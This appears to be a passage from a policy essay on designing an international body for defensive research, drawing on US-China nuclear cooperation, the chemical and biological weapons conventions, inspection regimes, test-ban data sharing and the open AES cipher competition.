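The Chinese case is more complicated than it appears in Ding's table. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes contacts going back to 1978, when a Chinese scientific delegation visited the laboratory. Chinese physicists later spent long periods working at its particle accelerator. In 1982 Agnew, by then retired as the laboratory's director, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. He brought home a Chinese request for help with permissive action links.

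The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. The objection seems weaker than in Pakistan's case, because China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and the treaty counts it as a nuclear-weapon state. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked a basic safety feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally detonates at a single point. They proposed cooperation that would begin with scientific research and include weapons safety. The State Department restricted the cooperation to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Much of the work moved to civilian institutes, and Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists.

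A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox then accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and cooperation between the weapons laboratories stopped in 1999. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by spying but had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also pointed out that contact between the laboratories could be valuable for safety. Hecker says Congress and the government ignored this advice.

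During an attempt to revive the programme in 2004, the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and the laboratories never resumed their programme. Civilian cooperation continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material.

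Hecker is defending a programme he helped create, but his account suggests that a shortage of contact was only part of the problem. American scientists had known some of their Chinese counterparts for more than a decade but didn't have permission to work with them on weapons safety. China also had another possible source of help in Russia, whose weapons scientists began working with China's in the early 1990s and have apparently continued ever since. By 1994 Hecker's team suspected that Russia might already have helped China with its locks.

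Hecker's account also suggests that personal contact meant to spread safety can pass on tacit knowledge that is useful for far more than safety. He thinks that Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories trained people and connected experiments to computer models than in the details of any particular weapon. China has since rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along American lines, with a graduate school intended partly to keep such knowledge from dying out. Hecker believes that China would have built a first-class weapons programme anyway. He may be right, but the claim can't be tested. He also points out that when cooperation ended, the United States lost one of its few views into that programme.

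### What has survived

Some contact moved to universities and private organisations. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops that Stanford University held with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020. To avoid transferring sensitive technology, the participants studied what terrorists might do with radioactive material and what a good defence would need to achieve. The organisers reasoned that China could by then build whatever equipment it considered essential. Younger specialists from both countries took part in exercises based on imagined attacks, until the pandemic interrupted the programme.

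On 28 and 29 July 2026, American and Chinese experts met at a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing that their governments had built together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, hosted the meeting with two Chinese bodies. It says strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. According to Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, participants agreed that people must stay involved in every decision AI systems make inside nuclear facilities, and that such facilities should be off limits to military attack. They also discussed how AI could help guards test their defences against more realistic threats.

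Meetings like this keep a few experts in touch, and some of their ideas may reach officials. But two days of talks fall far short of the cross-testing that Sandia and the Russian institute did, and the participants have no authority to install anything.

### What this means for the research body

For simple defences, the body can publish its results and leave its members to build the defences themselves. Publication can also be enough for complicated defences if outside engineers can build and check them without help, as they do with published encryption standards. The body could test this before publication by giving the instructions to a team that had no part in the research. If the team fails, the members' engineers will probably need help too.

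That help would have to come from people. The body could lend its engineers to members for months at a time, bring members' engineers to its own laboratories, and run test sites where rivals try to break the same equipment. The centre outside Beijing already does something similar on a small scale, training people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smugglers. The body should host people who run power stations and hospitals as well as scientists, because the operators will have to make the defences work.

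This is a good argument for a permanent institution. The American and Russian laboratories needed years to reach the subject that mattered most to the Russians, and the arrangement then declined as budgets and relations changed. A temporary project might end just as its engineers were starting to trust each other. A permanent body could also replace people gradually, so newcomers worked alongside colleagues who already had the contacts. But it could not stop a government from keeping its scientists at home. After 2013 China severely restricted foreign travel by participants in Hecker's meetings, which then had to take place mostly in China.

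A body that did its own research could also ease both of Ding's fears. A defence it developed from scratch would contain fewer of any member's secrets, and publishing the complete design would let every member look for hidden weaknesses. Reagan's Reykjavik offer, by contrast, would have left Soviet engineers dependent on whatever the Americans chose to hand over.

Installing a defence would still be somewhat difficult where it has to fit inside equipment that a member keeps secret. The body could then build a mock-up of the equipment, teach the member's engineers to install the defence in it, and let them do the real installation alone. This would work less well for something like a modern permissive action link, because a realistic mock-up would reveal how a warhead works.

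### RAND's objection

RAND doubts that the United States should cooperate with China on technical AI safety at all, largely because safety and capability overlap, as Bucknall and colleagues also describe. For example, research on how neural networks work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers with limited access to advanced chips. Safer systems might also lead armed forces to rely on AI where it was still unreliable, much as better locks might have led Pakistan to keep its weapons more ready for use.

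RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably discover most of these methods themselves, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. It therefore prefers subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and agreed warning signs of dangerous behaviour. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations that existed in January 2025 required some form of it.

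The research body's publications would already spread the capabilities that worry RAND, and regular contact between researchers would spread more. An engineer who spends a year helping a rival secure its AI systems will pass on some general skill in building them. The body could reduce this risk by limiting its exchanges to subjects such as hardening power-grid software, which rely less on the skills needed to build powerful AI. On AI safety itself, RAND's caution seems justified, at least for methods that clearly make models more capable.

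RAND also wants American and Chinese experts to start meeting now, because they may need to cooperate at short notice. But the safer subjects it proposes may not involve the experts who would be needed. The State Department made a similar choice in the 1990s when it restricted cooperation with China to nuclear materials and non-proliferation. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related subjects. Talks on incident reporting could similarly bring together regulators and policy specialists who would have little part in securing an AI system in an emergency. For RAND's agenda to prepare the two countries for technical cooperation, some of the engineers who would do that work need to take part from the start, even if they discuss nothing more sensitive than how their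 laboratories handle accidents.

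## What existing treaty bodies show about sharing and inspecting

Rival states already have a legal duty to share some of what they know about defence. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons but protects every member's right to develop gas masks, detectors, antidotes and other means of protection. Article X of the treaty also requires members to help bring about the "fullest possible exchange" of protective equipment and scientific information about protection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty from The Hague, and its 193 members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The OPCW is the closest working precedent for a defensive research body, but in a typical year about two-thirds of its members do not file the one report that Article X requires.

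### The databank on protection against chemical weapons

Article X requires each member to report every year on its national programme for protecting people against chemical weapons. The OPCW's secretariat must keep a databank of freely available information about protection, plus anything else members provide, and share it with any member that asks. It must also give expert advice on request, as far as its resources allow.

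The treaty gave the secretariat 180 days to set up the databank, a deadline that passed in October 1997. According to OPCW's *The Content of the Protection and Assistance Databank and Its Use* (2025), the databank dates from December 2006, nine years after the deadline. The secretariat later rebuilt it, tested the new version in 2020 and moved it to an online hub in 2022.

Government officials with a password can use the databank to ask for training, file their annual reports, offer help in an emergency and post freely available information, such as research on protective equipment or advice on treating victims. Each member can see only its own entries, except for the freely available information, which everyone can see. The feature for posting that information is new, part of an upgrade that began in 2024.

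The OPCW does not guarantee that the information members post to its databank is accurate or complete, and it accepts no responsibility for what happens if someone acts on it. This is a sensible precaution, since it has not tested the material. But a hospital choosing how to decontaminate patients cannot find out from the databank whether a method works.

The annual reports are compulsory, yet only 69 members filed one in 2025, according to OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Of these, 52 had something to report and 17 said they had no protection programme. The total has varied between 53 and 78 a year since 2015, with no clear trend. By the end of 2025, 165 members had reported at least once, up from 160 at the end of 2022, according to the 2023 edition of the same report. Most members have therefore complied at some point and then missed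 years or stopped. The OPCW's account of 2025 gives no figure for how many members consult the databank, so it is hard to tell whether anyone depends on it.

Even a member that reports may tell the others very little. China, India and Pakistan classified their 2025 reports, and China and India have classified every report they have filed since 2015. For a classified report, the databank shows only that the member filed it and whether the member has a programme. Russia filed an unclassified report every year from 2015 to 2025, and the United States did so every year except 2023, but other members cannot read those in the databank either. Under the treaty, the reports are meant to make national programmes more transparent, but they mostly do so only for the secretariat.

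The poor record probably has two causes. Governments with serious programmes have reason to be vague, because a full account of their protection against chemical weapons would show an enemy which poisons their detectors miss and which cities have no antidotes. Many of the missing reports also belong to small states that may have nothing to declare and few officials to declare it. The OPCW sends many reminders, which may help small states report but don't make disclosure any safer for governments with serious programmes.

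A defensive research body that relied on members to share their best work would probably end up with a similar databank. This is the main reason for it to do its own research. It could then publish a detector design without asking any member to reveal what its existing detectors can do, and it could test the design and vouch for the results.

### What the OPCW does besides the databank

The OPCW's training seems more useful than its databank. In 2025 it ran 55 courses and other activities on protection, 27 of them in person, for more than 1,100 people. Doctors in Nairobi and Dhaka practised receiving and decontaminating casualties, and specialists in Slovakia trained with live chemical agents. The OPCW also trained 136 Ukrainian experts that year, sent two technical teams to Ukraine and delivered seven chemical detectors. Ukraine had said in every report it had filed since 2015 that it had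 no protection programme. The help came through instructors and equipment, which seems consistent with the experience of American and Russian weapons laboratories.

A new scheme for training instructors could help spread know-how more widely. Participants study online, attend a workshop at the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands, teach a course at home with a mentor's guidance, and then return for a second workshop. A research body could use this method to teach engineers to install its defences, since it could not send its own staff to every power station.

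Article X also lets a member ask for help if it believes an enemy has attacked it, or threatened to attack it, with chemical weapons. The OPCW's director-general must pass the request within 12 hours to members that have volunteered to assist, begin an investigation within 24 hours and normally finish it within another 72. The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, then decides by simple majority whether to send more help, so no single government can block the decision. The voluntary fund for assistance held only about €1.7 million at the end of 2025, more than a quarter of it interest, and only Iran and Peru have signed agreements to supply help on demand.

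The OPCW does little defensive research. Its *Invitation to Apply for Funding for Research Projects in 2027* (2026) describes a programme that has supported small projects since 2000, but these concern peaceful uses of chemistry in developing countries and countries moving to a market economy. Its laboratory in the Netherlands, fully operational since 2023, does some scientific work alongside its training. The OPCW has the members, instructors and laboratory that a defensive research body for chemistry would need, but it has never had a large research programme whose results all its members use for protection.

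The OPCW's best shared technical resource exists for inspection. In January, OPCW (2026) announced the latest release of its Central Analytical Database, a collection of reference measurements that chemists use to identify substances. The database covers six methods, including infrared and mass spectrometry, and inspectors can use a smaller version on site. Unlike the entries in the protection databank, these measurements do not show how well any country could withstand an attack.

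### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has even less institutional machinery. In a message to negotiators on 7 December 2026, António Guterres said it has no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no means of verification (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the talks, still gives the treaty some credit because, in the half-century since it took effect, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared.

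Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A review conference in 2022 set up a working group to try again. The conference asked the group to recommend how to establish two mechanisms, one for reviewing science and technology and the other for cooperation and assistance.

Under the current draft, the science mechanism would have a review group open to all members and a smaller committee of experts to write its reports. It could also set up temporary groups to study particular subjects. The experts would serve as individuals and declare conflicts of interest, but negotiators have not agreed what should happen to an expert who hides one. Richer members could use the cooperation mechanism to help others with, for example, disease surveillance and laboratory safety. It would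 have a small steering group, a larger advisory group and a trust fund.

Neither mechanism would be a research body. The science mechanism would assess other people's work, and speakers at an event described by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026) agreed that it should remain strictly advisory. It would still be an improvement, because members could hear the same account of what a new technology makes possible before they argued about what to do.

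### What is blocking agreement

The working group decides by consensus, so any delegation can block a decision. Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, recorded that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and had to continue into 2026. By August 2026 it had spent 50 working days on substantive discussions.

When the group met again on 17 August, the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, began with text that delegations had already accepted in informal talks, but some then refused to accept it in the formal session. The mood improved as delegates moved into small groups to discuss particular disputes, and by the end of the week they had informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text. But they agreed to each part on the understanding that they would adopt the whole, so none of it is binding unless they do.

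The remaining disputes are more about control and money than science. Importing countries want to be able to challenge governments that refuse to sell them biological equipment, and exporting countries want to keep the final say over what they sell. Delegations also disagree over whether the new mechanisms should work by consensus and how much authority the annual meeting of members should have. Iran and Russia raised objections in earlier sessions, and the week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the treaty.

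The United States objected to wording that would let donors other than member states, such as the European Union, pay into the trust fund, although every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. The United States was also the only state that refused to join a consensus on how to choose the scientific experts.

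The two mechanisms are politically linked. In August, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two would mirror each other. Countries that mainly want help and countries that mainly want scientific review can each hold back what the other wants, so a dispute over export licences can delay a panel of biologists.

The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It opened on time, with everything left over from August still to settle. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events named the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as the obvious choice for investigations and scientific advice.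 A report adopted in December would still have to go to the next review conference, in 2027.

The lesson for a defensive research body is to settle as little as possible by consensus. Members could negotiate the founding rules once and then let a majority or a scientific board choose the projects. It would also help to keep export controls out of the founding talks, although countries that cannot buy the equipment needed to use the body's results will want to raise them.

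### Secret defensive biology

The Biological Weapons Convention permits pathogens for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", in types and quantities that those purposes justify. A laboratory needs anthrax to test an anthrax vaccine, and it may want to produce a realistic aerosol to test a gas mask. If it works in secret, neighbouring states see a government growing dangerous bacteria and learning how to spread them. They may start secret defensive research of their own, which looks just as bad to the first government.

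The best-known example comes from the United States. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reported on three secret projects that the government regarded as defensive. In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested models of a Soviet bomblet designed to scatter germs. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed. The factory produced harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. Project Jefferson included a plan to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal, and to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

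Each project had a reasonable defensive purpose. A government that does not know how a bomblet spreads its contents cannot easily plan to protect people from it. But the treaty exempts protective work only from its ban on germs and toxins, not from its ban on weapons designed to deliver them. US officials had disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations on defensive biology that members exchange as a confidence-building measure. Six weeks before the report appeared, it had rejected the draft verification protocol, partly because it thought inspections would endanger national security and commercial secrets, and other governments could easily connect that rejection to the undeclared projects.

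Suspicion had done more damage on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the United States had a secret programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found nothing. Alibek defected the following year and had reason to present himself as sincere. Soviet leaders may also have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did. Still, his account suggests that secrecy about defence can help a government persuade its scientists to work on offence.

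The accusations continue. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons and asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. In Geneva, Russia has been pressing for members to declare their military laboratories abroad. Its claims about Ukraine were unsupported, but such claims are easier to make when defensive laboratories are closed to outsiders.

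An international body could take over some of this work. If scientists from the United States and Russia had tested the vaccine together against the modified anthrax in a laboratory open to both, each country would have known what the other was doing with the strain. The laboratory could report whether the vaccine worked without publishing the recipe for the strain. Bacchus and Clear Vision are harder cases. A study of how to build a germ factory without attracting attention would help terrorists even more than defenders, so the body would have to refuse it under the rules suggested earlier for dangerous research. The most alarming projects would therefore stay in national programmes, and sharing the easier ones would not remove the suspicion they cause. Governments could reduce that suspicion by declaring that the projects exist and letting foreign officials visit.

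### What inspectors check

Inspectors check what a country physically has, whereas a research body would share knowledge. A country under full inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check its accounts by weighing and sampling that material. They also seal containers and leave cameras in place between visits. They aim to detect quickly if enough material for one bomb has gone missing, which the agency takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

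This system could not detect a plant that a country had not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme, partly at sites next to those they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the countries that accept it. They can, for example, wipe surfaces with a cloth and check it for particles of enriched uranium.

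Chemical weapons inspectors spent most of their first 25 years watching countries destroy their stockpiles. They verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes, which was everything eight states had declared in the most dangerous category. The last of it was destroyed in July 2023. Most inspections are now at industrial sites, which accounted for 200 of the 229 carried out in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Eleven of those sites handled the highest-risk chemicals, and 137 were ordinary chemical plants that could be adapted to make more dangerous chemicals.

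The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. No member has ever requested one. Syria is the most serious test of the routine system. It declared its chemical weapons in 2013 and let inspectors oversee their destruction, but the OPCW was still trying to resolve gaps in the declaration when the Syrian government fell in December 2024. As with the IAEA in Iraq, inspectors were much better at checking what a government had declared than at finding what it had not declared.

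Both organisations have to keep many secrets. The OPCW's public report still refers to one of the eight countries that had chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because that country asked not to be named. A company that lets inspectors into its factory expects them not to describe the process to its competitors. Staff at a defensive research body would instead publish as much as they safely could.

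### Sharing test-ban data with everyone

The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, based in Vienna, runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. Most of the network's 337 planned stations and laboratories are working. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, others record sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and a fourth kind samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The measurements go to a data centre in Vienna, which identifies signals from the same event and works out where and when it happened.

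Every country that has signed the treaty can get both the raw measurements and the analysis. Governments with their own seismologists can check the centre's work, and others can use its bulletins. The organisation tells members what the stations recorded and leaves them to judge whether a country has broken the treaty. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so no government had to take American intelligence on trust.

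Members also use the data for purposes unrelated to weapons. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the organisation began sending measurements to tsunami warning centres, and in 2011 its stations tracked radioactive material from the Fukushima accident around the world. These uses give governments that do not feel threatened by nuclear tests a reason to keep the stations running.

The treaty has never taken effect, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. As a result, the organisation cannot send inspectors to the scene of a suspected test, and members supply their data voluntarily. In August 2019, days after an accident at a Russian naval test site released radiation, several Russian air-sampling stations stopped transmitting. Russia pointed out that it was not obliged to send the data. Stations in other countries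 kept working, but the Russian data was missing when Russia's neighbours most wanted to know what was in the air.

A defensive research body could run sensors on the same principle, testing sewage for new pathogens or monitoring the internet for new kinds of attack, and send the measurements to every member at once. But sewage and network traffic reveal more about a country than earthquakes do. A government that is happy to share seismic data may be much less willing to reveal that soldiers at a particular base are ill.

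### Why arms control is rare

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of reluctance explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they point out that two rivals who build up their forces at the same rate end up about as secure as before and much poorer, so both should prefer an agreement to build less. The usual explanation for why they don't reach one is that states cannot trust each other to comply. Monitoring ought to solve that, but Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring which reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the country that accepts it.

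Suppose an agreement to stop building a weapon would benefit countries A and B by 15 each. A country that cheats gains 40 if inspectors miss it and loses 60 if they catch it, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 40 per cent. If that chance equals the share of military sites open to inspectors, each country has to open 40 per cent of its sites. But a rival can also use the inspectors' reports to choose bombing targets and find weak defences. If opening every site would do a country 50 worth of harm, opening 40 per cent does 20, which is more than the 15 it gains from the agreement. Both countries would therefore refuse to sign, even if neither wants the weapon.

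Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that these three contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but spent years obstructing the inspectors sent to confirm this, particularly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's security. An enemy that wanted to kill him would have been interested in the same sites. The targets of an American and British bombing campaign in December 1998 included some of his security services, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States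 would do. Better inspections might therefore only have made him more reluctant to cooperate.

The theory also helps explain the agreements that succeeded. In the 1970s the superpowers limited their long-range missiles and verified the limits largely by counting silos from satellites. Knowing where the silos were did not let either side destroy the other's submarines, so both could accept being watched. Three historical cases cannot rule out other explanations, such as pressure from arms manufacturers or plain hostility, and hostile governments tend to be secretive anyway. But the theory fits Iraq better than the idea that a country resists inspection only when it has something forbidden to hide.

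### Whether publishing defences avoids the problem

A body that publishes its own research largely avoids the trade-off, because it can design a better air filter, for example, without anyone having to open a military base. The IBBIS screening tool mentioned by UNIDIR is a small working example. It gives companies that make custom DNA an open-source basis for checking whether a customer has ordered a dangerous sequence. A company in any country can use it without telling a foreign government anything about that country's defences.

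The body avoids the difficulty because it does not carry out inspections. A country could install every published defence and still build weapons in secret. Good defences would make those weapons less useful, but publishing them would not reveal that the weapons exist.

The trade-off also arises when the body needs to know how well its defences are working. A list of the power companies that had not installed a fix, for example, would be very useful to an attacker. The body could instead ask for national totals, or let members check their own systems and keep the results. UNIDIR describes a World Health Organization tool of the second kind, which guides a government through an assessment of its own biological risks and gives it a score. But countries may overrate themselves as readily in private as in public, and national totals are as hard to check as the chemical protection reports.

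Good defences could, however, make inspection easier to accept. If a base runs published software that withstands attackers who know how it works, an inspector gains very little by learning which software it is. Research can also produce inspection methods that reveal less. Researchers in Hamburg, for example, are developing an AI model that monitors an industrial fermenter for signs that someone has swapped the declared bacteria for a harmful strain, while protecting the details of the company's process. The work is at an early stage, but it is aimed at the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

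Either improvement could rescue the agreement in the example above.

| | Sites each country must open | Harm from what the rival learns | Saving from the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary inspection | 40% | 20 | 15 |
| Hardening cuts the harm of full openness from 50 to 30 | 40% | 12 | 15 |
| Better methods need half as much access | 20% | 10 | 15 |

Stronger defences could also make agreements harder to check, because governments rely on spying as well as inspection, and a rival with well-secured computers is harder to spy on. The superpowers faced this problem with missile tests. Each side listened to the radio signals that the other's missiles sent back in flight, and encrypting those signals would have hidden whether a missile broke the agreed limits. In a 1979 treaty they promised not to encrypt signals needed for verification, and in 1991 they banned most encryption of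 test data and agreed to exchange recordings. If the research body helped every defence ministry secure its networks, formal inspections would have to provide some of the information that intelligence agencies now get by spying. Countries should therefore expect to negotiate shared defences and inspections together.

### One body or two

There is a case for giving inspection and defensive research to one organisation, since they support each other. The OPCW already trains inspectors and emergency workers in the same laboratory. A chemist who can identify nerve agent in a soil sample can teach a fire brigade to do it, and the organisation needs only one set of instruments. Small states would also find a single body easier to keep up with. At the August talks in Geneva, some delegations had only one person available and could not follow all the small groups meeting at once.

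A body that both shares and inspects need not drive rivals away. Russia filed its protection report with the OPCW every year despite bitter disputes between them. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers for trying to break into the OPCW's computer network, and in 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council. The filings show some willingness to keep up routine cooperation, though filing a report is a much smaller commitment than relying on another organisation's defences.

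The experience of Iran and the IAEA is less encouraging. The agency was founded on a bargain of technology in return for restraint, so it both promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. If the IAEA had also supplied the software protecting Iran's hospitals, Iran would have had to choose between acting on its anger at the inspectors and getting the next security update, and it might well have stopped trusting the updates.

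A research body needs members to tell it about their weaknesses, and they will be more candid if it has no power to report them for violations. An engineer from a power company should be able to ask for help with a badly protected control system without wondering who will read the notes. If the same staff also carried out inspections, they would have conflicting duties, because inspectors must keep a factory's secrets while researchers should usually share useful defences.

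The research body and the inspectorate would probably work better as separate organisations that share methods but not files. The research body could develop seals, sensors and ways of checking computer chips, publish the designs and invite every member to try to defeat them. Inspectors could then use equipment that both the inspecting and the inspected country had already examined, as the Russian institute and Sandia did with their systems for monitoring warheads. Only the inspectorate would receive the inspectors' findings.

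Separating research from inspection would cost more, and the research body could not make its help conditional on good behaviour as an inspectorate might. It would also depend on someone else to notice if a member was expanding its offensive forces behind the shared defences, the danger Drexler wants verification to address. But another advantage of separation is that the research body could be inspected by an outside organisation. It would need to be, because a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens or tests powerful AI will attract the same suspicions as a national one, wherever its staff come from, and members would have little reason to believe the results if it inspected itself.

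## Keeping the body neutral: lessons from open science

An outside inspector can confirm that a laboratory is not making weapons, but not that it has published its results honestly. A government considering the body's designs for protecting its power stations will want to know whether a rival has tampered with those designs.

In 1968 Soviet physicists announced that T-3, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine, had heated gas to about ten million degrees. Many Western physicists doubted it. The Soviet team invited a British group to Moscow, and in 1969 the visitors confirmed the temperature with their own laser equipment. Western laboratories soon began building machines of the same kind. Nobody had to trust the Soviet government, because the British had checked the claim with instruments they understood. The visit was possible because both countries had largely stopped treating fusion as secret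 by then.

### The norms of open science

*The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms that scientists expect each other to follow. All four would help a defensive research body, but military secrecy undermines them.

| Norm | What it asks of scientists | What it offers the body | How military secrecy undermines it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common ownership (Merton calls it "communism") | Share findings and keep only the credit | Every member can use every result | Governments keep their best work |
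| Universalism | Judge a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it | Chinese and American results face the same tests | When the evidence is secret, outsiders can judge only the source |
| Disinterestedness | Do not bend results for personal gain | Members can use work by people with national loyalties | Few people are in a position to catch a biased result |
| Organised scepticism | Suspend judgement until the evidence is in | Rivals search for flaws before relying on a design | Anyone who finds a flaw may have orders to keep it quiet |

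Disinterestedness does not require unusually honest people. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than anyone else, and thought fraud was rare because other experts could check their results. His claim that science had virtually no fraud now looks too optimistic, but his explanation still seems right, since many of the false results discovered since then went unchecked for years. The body therefore needs a system that lets its members' experts check each other's work, and this matters more than finding impartial staff.

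National loyalty can overwhelm these norms. Ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto in 1914 supporting their country's side in the war. British, French and German academics soon accused each other of dishonesty and incompetence. Merton points out that accusing someone of national bias makes sense only if people still think bias is wrong. But that shared belief would be little help to a body whose American and Chinese staff had stopped believing each other during a crisis.

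Merton also warned that laypeople often can't tell real science from an imitation. Most ministers are laypeople, so each member government needs its own experts who can test the body's work and explain it.

### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought openness could prevent a nuclear arms race. He joined the American and British bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes the memoranda he wrote to American leaders during and after the war.

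Bohr observed that countries had begun secret nuclear research partly because they feared being left behind. If every country could see what the others were doing, including their military preparations, each could judge the real danger. He wanted the leading country to offer this openness early, because an offer made well into the race would look like coercion. He thought even a rejected offer would help, since a government that refused would seem to lack confidence in its cause. In 1945 he also proposed a standing committee of experts to follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls on nuclear materials. It would have been permanent and international, like a defensive research body, but its job would have been to advise on controls.

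Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's approach in September 1944 and agreed to have him watched in case he leaked secrets to the Russians. By the time Bohr published his open letter to the United Nations, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and the Korean War began 16 days after the letter came out. The letter first appeared in Russian only in 1985, introduced by Suvorov's *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*. Oppenheimer wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, so he wanted to approach its government very early, while it was still an ally.

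Bohr asked governments to reveal what Coe and Vaynman think governments most need to hide, such as weak defences. A research body would avoid this problem by being open only about its own work.

### How the world got a cipher it could trust

Encryption is the best evidence that rivals can rely on the same published defence. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A good cipher stays secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

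In the 1990s many cryptographers distrusted US encryption policy. In 1993 the government announced the Clipper Chip, which used a secret cipher called SKIPJACK and let officials with a court order recover the key. Five outside experts examined SKIPJACK and reported no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) reports that this changed few minds. When the government published SKIPJACK in 1998, the cipher looked strong for its key length, but it had failed to win trust while it was secret because people had to take a small panel's word for its security.

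Meanwhile, the older public standard was becoming easier to break. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found one of its keys in 56 hours by trying one after another. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, decided to choose a replacement through an open international competition. Smid, who was in charge of the work at NIST, gives an insider's account.

NIST first held a public workshop on the requirements, where participants settled the most contentious one, the length of the key. Entrants had to submit a full description, source code and their own analysis of known attacks, and had to let anyone use the winning cipher for free. NIST had no money to offer them. It received 21 entries, of which 15 were complete. They came from a dozen countries, though not from China or Russia.

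Cryptographers then tried to break the entries. At the first conference, in 1998, audience members suggested attacks while the designers were still answering questions. By the second, in Rome, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15. Of the attendees who gave opinions there, 84 wanted to reject Deutsche Telekom's entry and one wanted to keep it. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had 77 in favour and one against. At the final conference, a panellist for each of the five finalists said which competing design they would choose. The panellists for the other four all named Rijndael, provided it had extra rounds of scrambling. NIST chose Rijndael in 2000 without adding the rounds and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

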